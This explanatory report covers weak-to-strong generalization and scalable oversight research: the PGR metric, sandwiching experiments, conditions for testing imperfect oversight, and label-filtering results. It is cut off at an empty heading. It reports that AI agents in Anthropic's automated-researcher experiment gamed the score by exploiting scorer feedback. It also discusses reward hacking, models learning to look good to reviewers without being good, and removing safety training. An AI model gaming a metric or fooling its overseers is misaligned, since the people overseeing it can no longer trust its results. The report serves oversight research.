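# What "weak-to-strong" means in generative-model research, and which experiments test imperfect oversight

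## What did "weak-to-strong" first mean, and what else now carries the name?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable language model trained on a less capable model's answers can become more accurate than the model that supplied them. OpenAI researchers named it in 2023, using the weak model as a stand-in for people and the strong one for future AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The name then spread to methods that compute a new model from two saved copies of an old one, methods that use small models to steer a large one as it generates text, and experiments in which weak models judge the arguments of stronger ones. Only some of these involve a weak supervisor training a stronger model.

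### Feedback from people who cannot check the work

Developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant largely through feedback. People read its outputs and mark the better ones, and training then makes similar outputs more likely. The overseer is the person or model that supplies this feedback, through judgments, labels or demonstrations. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe that the procedure works very well as long as overseers can tell good output from bad. They also describe a case where they can't, in which an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

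Reviewers can still give ratings in that situation, and some of the ratings will be wrong. Random mistakes tend to average out over many examples, but consistent ones do not. If reviewers always overlook the same kind of flaw, training rewards that flaw. It is an open question whether a model trained this way can do better than its overseer or only learns to match it, mistakes included.

### How a language model gets its training

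A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the token probabilities. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A generator is a model that produces open-ended output such as text, code or images, whereas a classifier picks from a fixed set of labels.

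The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The calculation also works on text that the model did not write, so researchers can compare the log-probabilities that two models assign to the same answer. Several methods now called weak-to-strong depend on this comparison.

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained or "base" model has learned a lot from this text but does not readily follow instructions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage shows what that stage changed.

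Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, curated set of prompts with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Here the overseer has to be able to produce a good response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only requires the overseer to recognize one. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of preferring one response over another to the difference between their scores: equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring responses. What it maximizes is

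average reward − β × KL(assistant, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, describe the trade-off in setting β. A high value keeps the assistant close to where it began, and a low one invites reward hacking, in which the assistant earns high scores with outputs that are not in fact good.

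Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Reinforcement learning can also work without human judgment where an automatic check exists, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a test that code must pass. If the check is reliable, this kind of training signal, called a verifiable reward, does not contain an overseer's mistakes.

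### The 2023 experiment

Nobody could test human supervision of superhuman models in 2023, because such models did not exist. Burns and colleagues therefore used a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the superhuman one. For each task, they did the following.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the correct answers. This was the weak supervisor. It then labelled a fresh set of examples, and got some of them wrong.
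2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when its training data are correct.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so at the widest gaps a model of roughly GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4. There were three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to a choice between two labels. The second was chess puzzles, the only task in which the model generated its answer, which was a single move, the best next one. The third was reward modelling on the data behind ChatGPT, where the model had to predict which of two responses a person preferred. Burns and colleagues did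 not train an assistant against the reward model.

There is reason to expect this to fail, because training on weak labels pushes the student to reproduce them, errors included. But Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should already represent, from pretraining, whether code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only have to elicit this ability rather than teach the task, and the student can apply it even to examples that its supervisor got wrong. Students did beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, though by very different margins.

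Machine learning already had related ideas. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, but the teacher is normally the more capable model. Work on noisy labels deals with wrong answers in training data, often assuming that the errors are random. A weak model instead fails on the hard examples, and a student could learn that pattern of errors.

### Performance gap recovered

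To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the strong ceiling 80, the student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling, but it can fall outside that range. A student scoring 55 in the same example would have a PGR of −0.25. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports a student that outperformed its ceiling model on ScienceWorld, a set of interactive tasks, which would put the PGR above 1. This is possible because the ceiling is the score of one model after one kind of training, and a different training method can beat it.

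PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling. It is 0.5 when the supervisor scores 78, the student 79 and the ceiling 80, and also when they score 40, 60 and 80. Nor does it measure what the strong model would have scored with a good prompt and no weak labels. Computing PGR requires ground truth both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so nobody can compute it on the tasks that motivated the experiment, where no one has the right answers.

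Researchers still try to raise PGR, and AI agents now do too. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising published methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the weak teacher and a 4-billion-parameter model as the student. They reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude model then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's technical write-up adds that the agents gamed the measure in ways the company had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results disappeared in production. A PGR close to 1 on one dataset is therefore fairly weak evidence of a method's value elsewhere.

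### What "weak" and "strong" refer to in later work

The name soon spread to other methods. In August 2024, *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) listed the OpenAI experiment under weak-to-strong generalization, alongside a search procedure and a way of extrapolating a model's weights. Six uses are now common enough to need separate names.

- Label supervision is the 2023 arrangement. "Weak" is the small model that produces the labels, and "strong" is the larger student that trains on them.
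- With weak demonstrations, the small model supplies whole worked attempts. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) the strong model trains on the written reasoning of a much weaker one, and in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* on records of the actions that a weaker one took.
- Weight extrapolation has no small model in it. For Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, "weak" means two checkpoints of a single model, from before and after preference training, and "strong" means the new model they get by moving the weights further in the same direction. The version published in 2025, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, no longer has "weak-to-strong" in its title.
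- In decoding guidance the strong model is a large one that stays frozen. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use a small model, in its versions before and after tuning, to choose among the large model's partial outputs as it writes.
- Transfer of training gains takes what a round of training changed in a small, "weak" model and applies that change to a larger, "strong" one. Zhu and colleagues do this with preference training and Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, with reinforcement learning. Neither team has the large model copy the small model's finished behaviour, which Feng and colleagues warn would carry over the small model's limitations as well.
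- Weak judges assess stronger models without training them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, have a judge model pick between two answers after reading arguments from models that are usually more capable than it is.

Some security research also applies the label to using a small model to help remove a large model's safety behaviour. This measures how durable safety training is and doesn't involve training a model under oversight. An older, unrelated use comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase for a scheme popularized by *FixMatch* (2020), in which a model's prediction on a weakly altered copy of an image serves as the label for a strongly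 altered copy.

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that update the strong model from methods that guide a frozen one. This distinction is a useful way to organize the list because a frozen model learns nothing from its guide, so we can't use it to study the effect of training on weak supervision.

It is not sufficient, though, because the methods that do update the strong model use very different signals. Under label supervision and weak demonstrations, the weak model's own errors go into the student's training data. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, the small model had learned from verifiable rewards, so the signal that reaches the large model began as a reliable check of correctness. "Weak" there describes the size and ability of the model that carries the signal, and we can infer little from it about the quality of the original signal. *Calibrating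 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) blurs the distinction between judging and training when it groups the 2023 experiment with that of Kenton and colleagues, as work on when weak evaluators can "directly judge or train stronger models". The 2023 experiment trained a student on weak labels, while Kenton and colleagues scored verdicts and trained nothing on them.

### A problem, a phenomenon or a technique?

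Part of the confusion goes back to the original paper, which uses "weak-to-strong" in several senses. Burns and colleagues use "weak-to-strong learning problem" for the question of how a weak supervisor can oversee a much smarter model. They introduce "weak-to-strong generalization" as the name for a phenomenon in which the student outperforms its supervisor, but an appendix on aligning superintelligence also refers to "weak-to-strong generalization techniques". Later work is no more consistent. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* defines the term as a scenario in which stronger models surpass their supervisors, then calls it a "paradigm" in the next sentence. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses it for techniques. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents weak-to-strong generalization as a form of fine-tuning, in effect distillation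 from the weak model into the strong one, but notes that distillation does not straightforwardly explain it.

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, people have mostly argued about how the term relates to scalable oversight, the effort to reliably supervise systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh treats them as two approaches to one problem. Scalable oversight improves the supervision signal, for instance by making a model argue against a copy of itself in front of the overseer. Weak-to-strong techniques accept a flawed signal and try to make the student generalize correctly from it, perhaps by changing the training objective. Ansh would like researchers to combine the two freely and compare them.

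Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, takes much the same view in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Either approach could in principle be enough on its own if it worked perfectly, but Leike expects to need both. People could compare responses with help from an AI assistant, then use a weak-to-strong technique to train a reward model on their choices. Leike is uneasy about relying on weak-to-strong generalization alone, because on tasks that no one can evaluate it amounts to a "leap of faith on generalization".

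Others on the forum think this compares unlike things. If scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a system whose work the overseer can only partly grade, then the 2023 experiment is a small model of that problem for testing methods, and plain fine-tuning on weak labels is hardly a method of its own. Someone replied in the same discussion that the term names a research area and a phenomenon, and that a technique would exist only once someone specified how people give demonstrations and how the student uses them. Kenton and colleagues list weak-to-strong generalization as one of several scalable oversight proposals, which places it within the field that Ansh compares it with.

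*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay that shares the paper's title, gives the strongest reason to keep the phenomenon apart from any technique. It calls the method "an approach to alignment (and capabilities)" and "reverse distillation", but argues that ordinary training on weak labels has the wrong objective because it rewards agreement with the weak model. The student can outperform its supervisor only by failing to meet that objective, and a strong enough student with enough data should meet it. Burns and colleagues concede that with unlimited data, perfect imitation would bring the PGR to zero.

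On that argument, plain fine-tuning displays the phenomenon without being designed to produce it. The 2023 paper also contains a technique, an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. The two readings therefore fit different parts of the same paper, and the dispute is smaller than it looks. The distinction between phenomenon and technique matters more when other work borrows the name. Zhou and colleagues call their search "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization", and it is a technique by which a weak model improves a strong one's output. But the strong model stays frozen, so there is no student that could outscore its teacher.

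## What would an experiment need in order to test imperfect oversight?

An experiment must do more than train the strong model to show whether flawed judgments can make a model better than its judges. The six conditions below are this report's own, but they draw on a 2021 proposal for testing human oversight and on weaknesses that Burns and colleagues acknowledged in their set-up.

### Sandwiching

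The proposal comes from Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understand less about medicine than the model could train it to give the best advice it can, and how they would know they had succeeded.

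In a sandwiching experiment, researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The more capable group trains the model first, which gives a reference score. The less capable group then tries to match that score without the experts' help, perhaps by splitting up the problem or by training assistant models to explain technical terms. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a coding model and people who can't code try to do as well. Cotra later endorsed a reader's demand that the second group train the model without the experts or any data from them.

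Nobody had tried this when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable 52-billion-parameter assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

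| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, simply asked | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either alone. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was far from full sandwiching. They didn't train the model, they showed participants the correct answer after each question, and on each task they excluded one of the five participants for outscoring the model without its help. The 2023 experiment did include training, but it used a small model in place of the non-experts and ground truth in place of the experts.

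### The six conditions

An experiment tests whether imperfect overseers can train a stronger generator to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. Everything the student learns about the task during training comes from the overseer. Ground truth plays no part in training, in selecting a model or in tuning the method.
2. The overseer's signal changes the strong model's weights.
3. The strong model is better at the task than the overseer.
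4. The output is open-ended, so the model can find answers that please the overseer and are wrong.
5. Something more reliable than the overseer scores the results, and the researchers compare them with the strong ceiling and a prompted baseline.
6. The overseer's errors resemble those that people would make.

Ground truth can help a student that never trains on it. When a large student learns from a much weaker model's labels, its accuracy often rises at first and then falls as it picks up the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried stopping at the peak, which they could find only by consulting the correct answers. On the language datasets, this raised the PGR (the share of the gap to the strong ceiling that the student closes) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping at a moment chosen with the weak labels. They call this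 cheating and don't count it as a valid method. Ground truth can also leak in more slowly, when researchers keep whichever method scores best against it. Burns and colleagues compared methods that way many times, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout. The overseer itself can learn from correct answers, as their small models did, provided the student receives only what the overseer passes on, mistakes included.

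Pretraining is harder to control. Language models learn largely from text written by people who can do the tasks in question, and that text very probably included simple science questions like those in one of the 2023 datasets. Weak labels then only have to bring out a performance that the student has already seen. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and it is one of two "disanalogies" they describe between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman models. No one has written down examples of superhuman work for a model to read, so superhuman abilities may be harder to elicit. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise vision models that had been pretrained without labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet. This is somewhat reassuring, although classifying images is very different from writing a program.

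The requirement that weights change excludes Bowman's experiment. Bowman and colleagues argue that if people can get reliable answers out of a frozen model, this is nearly as good as success in full sandwiching, because developers could then train on those answers. But the participants' combined vote was right on only 78% of the MMLU questions, and on 81% of those where it was most confident, so about a fifth of the answers would have been wrong for a student trained on them. An experiment on imperfect oversight should test whether the student would copy those errors or answer correctly despite them.

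If the strong model is no better than the overseer, the experiment is ordinary supervision. This is easy to overlook when people and models know different things. When asked directly, the model in Bowman's MMLU results was only as accurate as the average participant, and its best result only matched the participants' combined vote. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Careful cross-examination may therefore have contributed little to the gains. People could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it stops working as models improve.

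Open-ended output matters because it gives a student more ways to exploit an overseer's mistakes. With only two labels, the student can copy a wrong label but can't invent a more convincing way to be wrong. A program or an essay can fail in many ways, some of which a reviewer won't notice, and training can lead the student to those failures. One reader of Cotra's post thought the most likely failure by far was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The 2023 reward-modelling task couldn't show this because it didn't train a generator against the reward model, which Burns and colleagues list as future work.

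If the overseers also grade the finished student, one that has learned to fool them gets full marks, so the score has to come from a source that they can't influence and that makes fewer mistakes than they do. The score also has to be compared with two others. The strong ceiling shows how much improvement was available, and the prompted baseline shows how much of it required no overseer. A student that scores 72 may have a respectable PGR, but if the strong model scores 74 with a good prompt and no training, training on the weak labels made it worse. This could easily happen with large models. Burns and colleagues found that on seven language tasks, showing their largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt was often competitive with fine-tuning on ground truth.

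The last condition addresses the other disanalogy, which Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. A model pretrained on human writing has had much more practice predicting what people will say than predicting what small language models will say. Under human supervision, it might learn to give the answer its reviewer would give, including any mistakes. In the 2023 experiment, larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, and further tests suggested that students generalize better when errors are hard to imitate. Results with a small model as overseer may therefore be too optimistic. As one check, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results are similar.

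There is another difference, which I think matters at least as much for generators: human mistakes can depend on what the model says.

Unlike a small model that labels fresh examples without seeing the student's answers, a human reviewer reads the output under review. Recchia and colleagues showed people answers from a version of GPT-4 and told them it was usually, but not always, correct. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. In a separate study with 192 people, reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. If reviewers tend to believe whatever the generator outputs, their errors will match its errors, and training will reinforce them.

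### A non-programmer rates code

An experiment based on Cotra's coding example could meet nearly all of these requirements. Suppose someone who can't program asks a model for small tools, such as a script that splits a restaurant bill. For each request, the model writes two programs. The rater tries both on a few inputs, reads the model's explanations and picks one. DPO then updates the model on these choices. Engineers have written tests for each request, and neither the rater nor anyone running the training can see them.

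| Condition | Mark | Reason | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ground truth in training | Met | The rater's choices supply all the training data and decide when to stop | Someone keeps the checkpoint that passes the most tests |
| 2. Weights change | Met | DPO updates the model | The rater only picks the best of several programs |
| 3. Model better than overseer | Met | The model can write working programs and the rater can't | The requests are too hard for the model, however it is trained |
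| 4. Open-ended output | Met | A program can work on the inputs the rater tries and fail on others | The model only labels finished programs as good or bad |
| 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | Met if the tests are thorough | The engineers run the tests after training, on every version of the model | The tests cover only the inputs a rater would try |
| 6. Human-like errors | Mostly met | The rater is a person, though experts reviewing a huge codebase may make different mistakes | A small model replaces the rater |

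Suppose the model passes the tests on 50% of requests with a good prompt, and on 80% after training on the test results themselves. If it passes on 65% after training on the rater's choices, that training has closed half the gap between the prompted baseline and the ceiling. If it passes on 45% while the rater likes its programs more than before, it has learned to satisfy the rater at the expense of working code. The rater's approval could rise in both cases, so the experiment needs the tests to distinguish them.

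The example also shows why PGR isn't enough here. Someone who can't program would score about 0% if they had to write the code, so the 65% model would have a PGR of 0.81, but the untrained model would already have a PGR of 0.63. Almost any generator looks good compared with an overseer who can't do the task at all, so the prompted baseline is a more informative starting point.

### What can serve as the hidden check?

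Code is convenient because tests can check it. Cotra wanted sandwiching to focus on "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, which have no adequate automatic training signal. Results on those tasks are also the hardest to score. In practice, researchers have to look for open-ended tasks that do have a reliable check and then avoid training on that check.

Many papers use a chat benchmark instead. In AlpacaEval, for example, a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. This meets the fifth condition poorly. On a question the judge couldn't answer itself, its preference may have little to do with which answer is correct. The judge may also share the overseer's weaknesses. If both favour long, confident answers, a generator that learns to write them will win more often without being right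 more often. A win rate also has no ceiling for comparison, so beating the reference model 60% of the time doesn't show how good the answers could have been with correct supervision. Such a benchmark can still detect a large improvement in following instructions, but a higher score is weak evidence that a student has overcome its overseer's errors.

A judge model is more useful when it has specific things to look for, because its verdict is then much easier to trust than a general preference. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, adapted sandwiching to people who want a website but can't specify it as a professional would. Their system asks the user a series of small selection and ranking questions and turns the answers into a requirements document. A judge model then checks the document against each item on a hidden list of requirements. With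 Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requirements satisfied was 55%, up from 36% when the user and the model simply talked. The overseer is the weak point, because in the main comparison a model simulated the users. It had been given the hidden intent and told to act like a non-expert, so it may not have made a real customer's mistakes.

Human experts can sometimes score a model even when none of them knows the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can only say that a particular option is wrong. In the simplest case, each question has four options and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if it picks that option on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on about 30%. This estimates accuracy without an answer key, though only for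 questions with fixed options. The same judgments can also be used for training, but they are incomplete rather than mistaken, so this doesn't test how a student model handles an overseer's errors.

All of these checks depend on people, or on models with privileged information, knowing more than the system under test. In parts of mathematics, this is no longer possible. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Sandwiching in its original form needs experts who are better than the model, and there may be none in these areas. Proof checking can take their place. Mathematicians would rate proofs written in ordinary prose, and the model would train only on their ratings. Lean, a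 program that verifies every step of a formal proof, would then provide the final score.

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, 42% of which came with a complete Lean certificate. At the time, no one had compared the formal statements with the originals. That comparison can be quick. For a result that narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. Within days of the release, three other proofs were withdrawn and 14 needed repairs. An experiment on oversight would need proofs like these, which look right to a reader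 but contain a mistake, to test whether training on mathematicians' ratings makes such proofs more common.

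## What happens when a strong model learns from a weak model's labels or answers?

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weak model. If it instead learns to copy whole answers written by the weak model, the gain is often small, and the strong model can score far below what it would have scored with a good prompt and no training. The two methods also have different limitations as tests of imperfect oversight.

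### Labels in the 2023 experiment

The models in the 2023 experiment are long out of date, but researchers still compare later work with its results. Burns and colleagues began by simply fine-tuning the student on the weak labels.

| Task | Student's output | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
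| Chess puzzles | One move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Which of two responses a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

The language results were encouraging, and they account for most of the experiment's reputation. Reward modelling matters more for training assistants, but the students recovered very little there. Burns and colleagues left the reason for the difference open.

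Chess is the closest of these tasks to open-ended generation, though it is still quite different. The student chooses among a few dozen legal moves rather than two labels, so it can be wrong in more ways, but it never has to explain its move or carry out a plan.

The reward models only judged pairs of responses that already existed. As mentioned earlier, the 2023 experiment trained no generator against them.

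### Keeping the student from copying mistakes

A large student's accuracy can rise and then fall as it learns to repeat its supervisor's mistakes. In the reward-modelling task, the fall often began before the student had gone through the data once, so memorizing individual examples can't explain it.

Agreement rates are further evidence of copying. Students often agreed with their supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the questions.

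The confidence loss, the extra training term mentioned earlier, is meant to let the student disagree. In outline, the student minimizes

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, its own answer)

where CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the target, and "its own answer" is the student's current prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. Suppose the weak label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. With α at 0, training pushes that probability towards 0. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the probability is 0.75, so the student keeps its "yes".

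With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this technique raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. The technique depends on the student's own predictions being mostly right, since it reinforces the wrong ones too. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. It also lowered accuracy on some datasets.

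On chess, Burns and colleagues had more success with bootstrapping. The weakest model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled data for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. PGR had been high across small gaps between models and low across large ones, so several small steps worked better than one big step, especially for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and didn't improve reward modelling at all. A round of ordinary next-token training on the conversations, with the human preferences removed, raised the PGR for reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2.

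Some of the improvement may come from what the student could already do, rather than from training on weak labels. On seven of the language datasets, the researchers also put five weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt without training it. For the largest students, this worked as well as plain training or better, though training with the confidence loss generally beat prompting. A high PGR on these tasks can therefore reflect how easy the task is to elicit more than the effect of training.

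Still, training on weak labels made the correct distinction easier to read from the student's internal activations, even though those labels contained errors. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, averaged 72% accuracy when fitted with correct labels before the student was fine-tuned. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe fitted the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% after fine-tuning on correct labels. Because the probe itself needs correct labels, it can help diagnose what changed in the student but is not a method for learning from weak labels alone.

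### Choosing which labels to trust

Another approach is to leave out the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that uses the weak teacher's internal activations to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct. The student trained only on the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. It imitated those answers on multiple-choice questions and chess, and trained on them with reinforcement learning on maths.

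| Accuracy (%) | Multiple choice, 14B student | AIME competition maths, 8B student | Chess puzzles, 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 79.4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Student, unfiltered weak answers | 86.0 | 26.0 | 38.1 |
| Student, filtered weak answers | 87.1 | 26.6 | 44.1 |
| Student, correct answers | 87.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 |

The filter made a clear difference only on chess. On the other two tasks, the student already got most of the way to the ceiling by training on unfiltered answers from a much weaker teacher. The maths result is striking because about 31% of the answers that passed the filter were still wrong.

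The usual PGR formula can include performance the student had before training. On the multiple-choice questions, it gives a PGR of 0.97 for unfiltered training, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 with no training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score. On that measure, unfiltered training recovers 87% of the gap.

On chess, the student trained on filtered weak labels beat the one trained on correct moves, even though training on correct moves was supposed to set the ceiling. The two students trained on different puzzles. Training on the filtered puzzles with the database's correct moves gave 43.6% accuracy, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because training on weak labels for puzzles with the same spread of difficulty,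 chosen without the filter, gave only 35.9%.

The filter had to learn from ground truth. For multiple choice and maths, this came from a different dataset of the same kind, and for chess it came from other puzzles in the same database. This setup is realistic where an answer key exists for easier or better-studied questions, but it poorly represents oversight of tasks that nobody can check. The filters also became less reliable when the researchers moved them to a different kind of task.

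The most accurate labels may not produce the best student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for linear students, a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student does better when the supervisors' largest errors lie in directions that it can't represent and so can't learn. Unlabelled data alone can't show which case applies, so choosing between supervisors requires some correct labels. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which isn't linear.

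### What happens when agents can see the score?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) is the technical account of Anthropic's experiment with AI agents. The experiment used three yes/no tasks: judging which of two chat responses is better, whether a maths solution is correct, and whether a program is correct. The PGRs mentioned earlier, 0.23 for human-tuned methods and 0.97 for the agents, come from the chat task.

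The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get back the PGR on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. This breaks the first of the six conditions because correct labels determined which methods were kept, even though no student trained directly on a correct label supplied with the data.

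This kind of selection inflates the final number even if every agent behaves well. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.5, and each measurement had a random error of about 0.1, the best score would be around 0.75. Some agents also exploited regularities in the data and feedback from the scorer to get higher scores without making better use of the weak labels. Limiting the number of submissions prevented this only when the limit was extremely strict.

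A better test is whether a method found on one task works on another. The agents' best method also did well on the maths and coding tasks, but another leading method worked on maths and failed on code. These results are evidence that the agents found something more general than a trick for one dataset, although the researchers allowed some retuning on the new tasks.

The test at production scale went worse. Anthropic tried one of the agents' ideas, which was to correct weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own initial preferences. On Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of helpfulness preferences, this gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, and a weak teacher that is right 60% of the time picks B. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that A is better at about 61%, so the corrected label is A. If the strong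 model had started at 52%, the result would be about 42%, and the teacher's label would stand. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too slight to change many labels.

The method that The Decoder described as failing in production had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. Anthropic did not report a production test of the method that scored 0.97, so this failure doesn't show whether that method would work in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's preferences poorly, because they only tried having it choose between A and B in a single token.

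### Copying an answer means copying its wording

A full answer contains much more information than a label. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The problem asks how many roommates John has if Bob has 10 and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooked the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15 instead of 25.

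If the weak model had only labelled 15 as correct, the student would have had one wrong label to learn. When it copies the solution, it minimizes

−[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)]

where each probability depends on the question and on the tokens that the teacher wrote before that point. The student learns to skip the doubling, but it also learns the teacher's phrasing and layout. Even the marker that ends the answer counts as a token, so a student that copies brief solutions learns to stop early. Nothing in the sum distinguishes the token where the mistake occurs from the tokens around it. And once the teacher has made a mistake, training teaches the student to continue from it as the teacher did.

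The confidence loss is also hard to apply when the answer is a paragraph. With two labels, the student's own answer is the one to which it assigns the higher probability. A paragraph has no short list of alternatives, and Yang, Ma and Liu looked for a method that would work without one.

### Maths solutions from a weaker teacher

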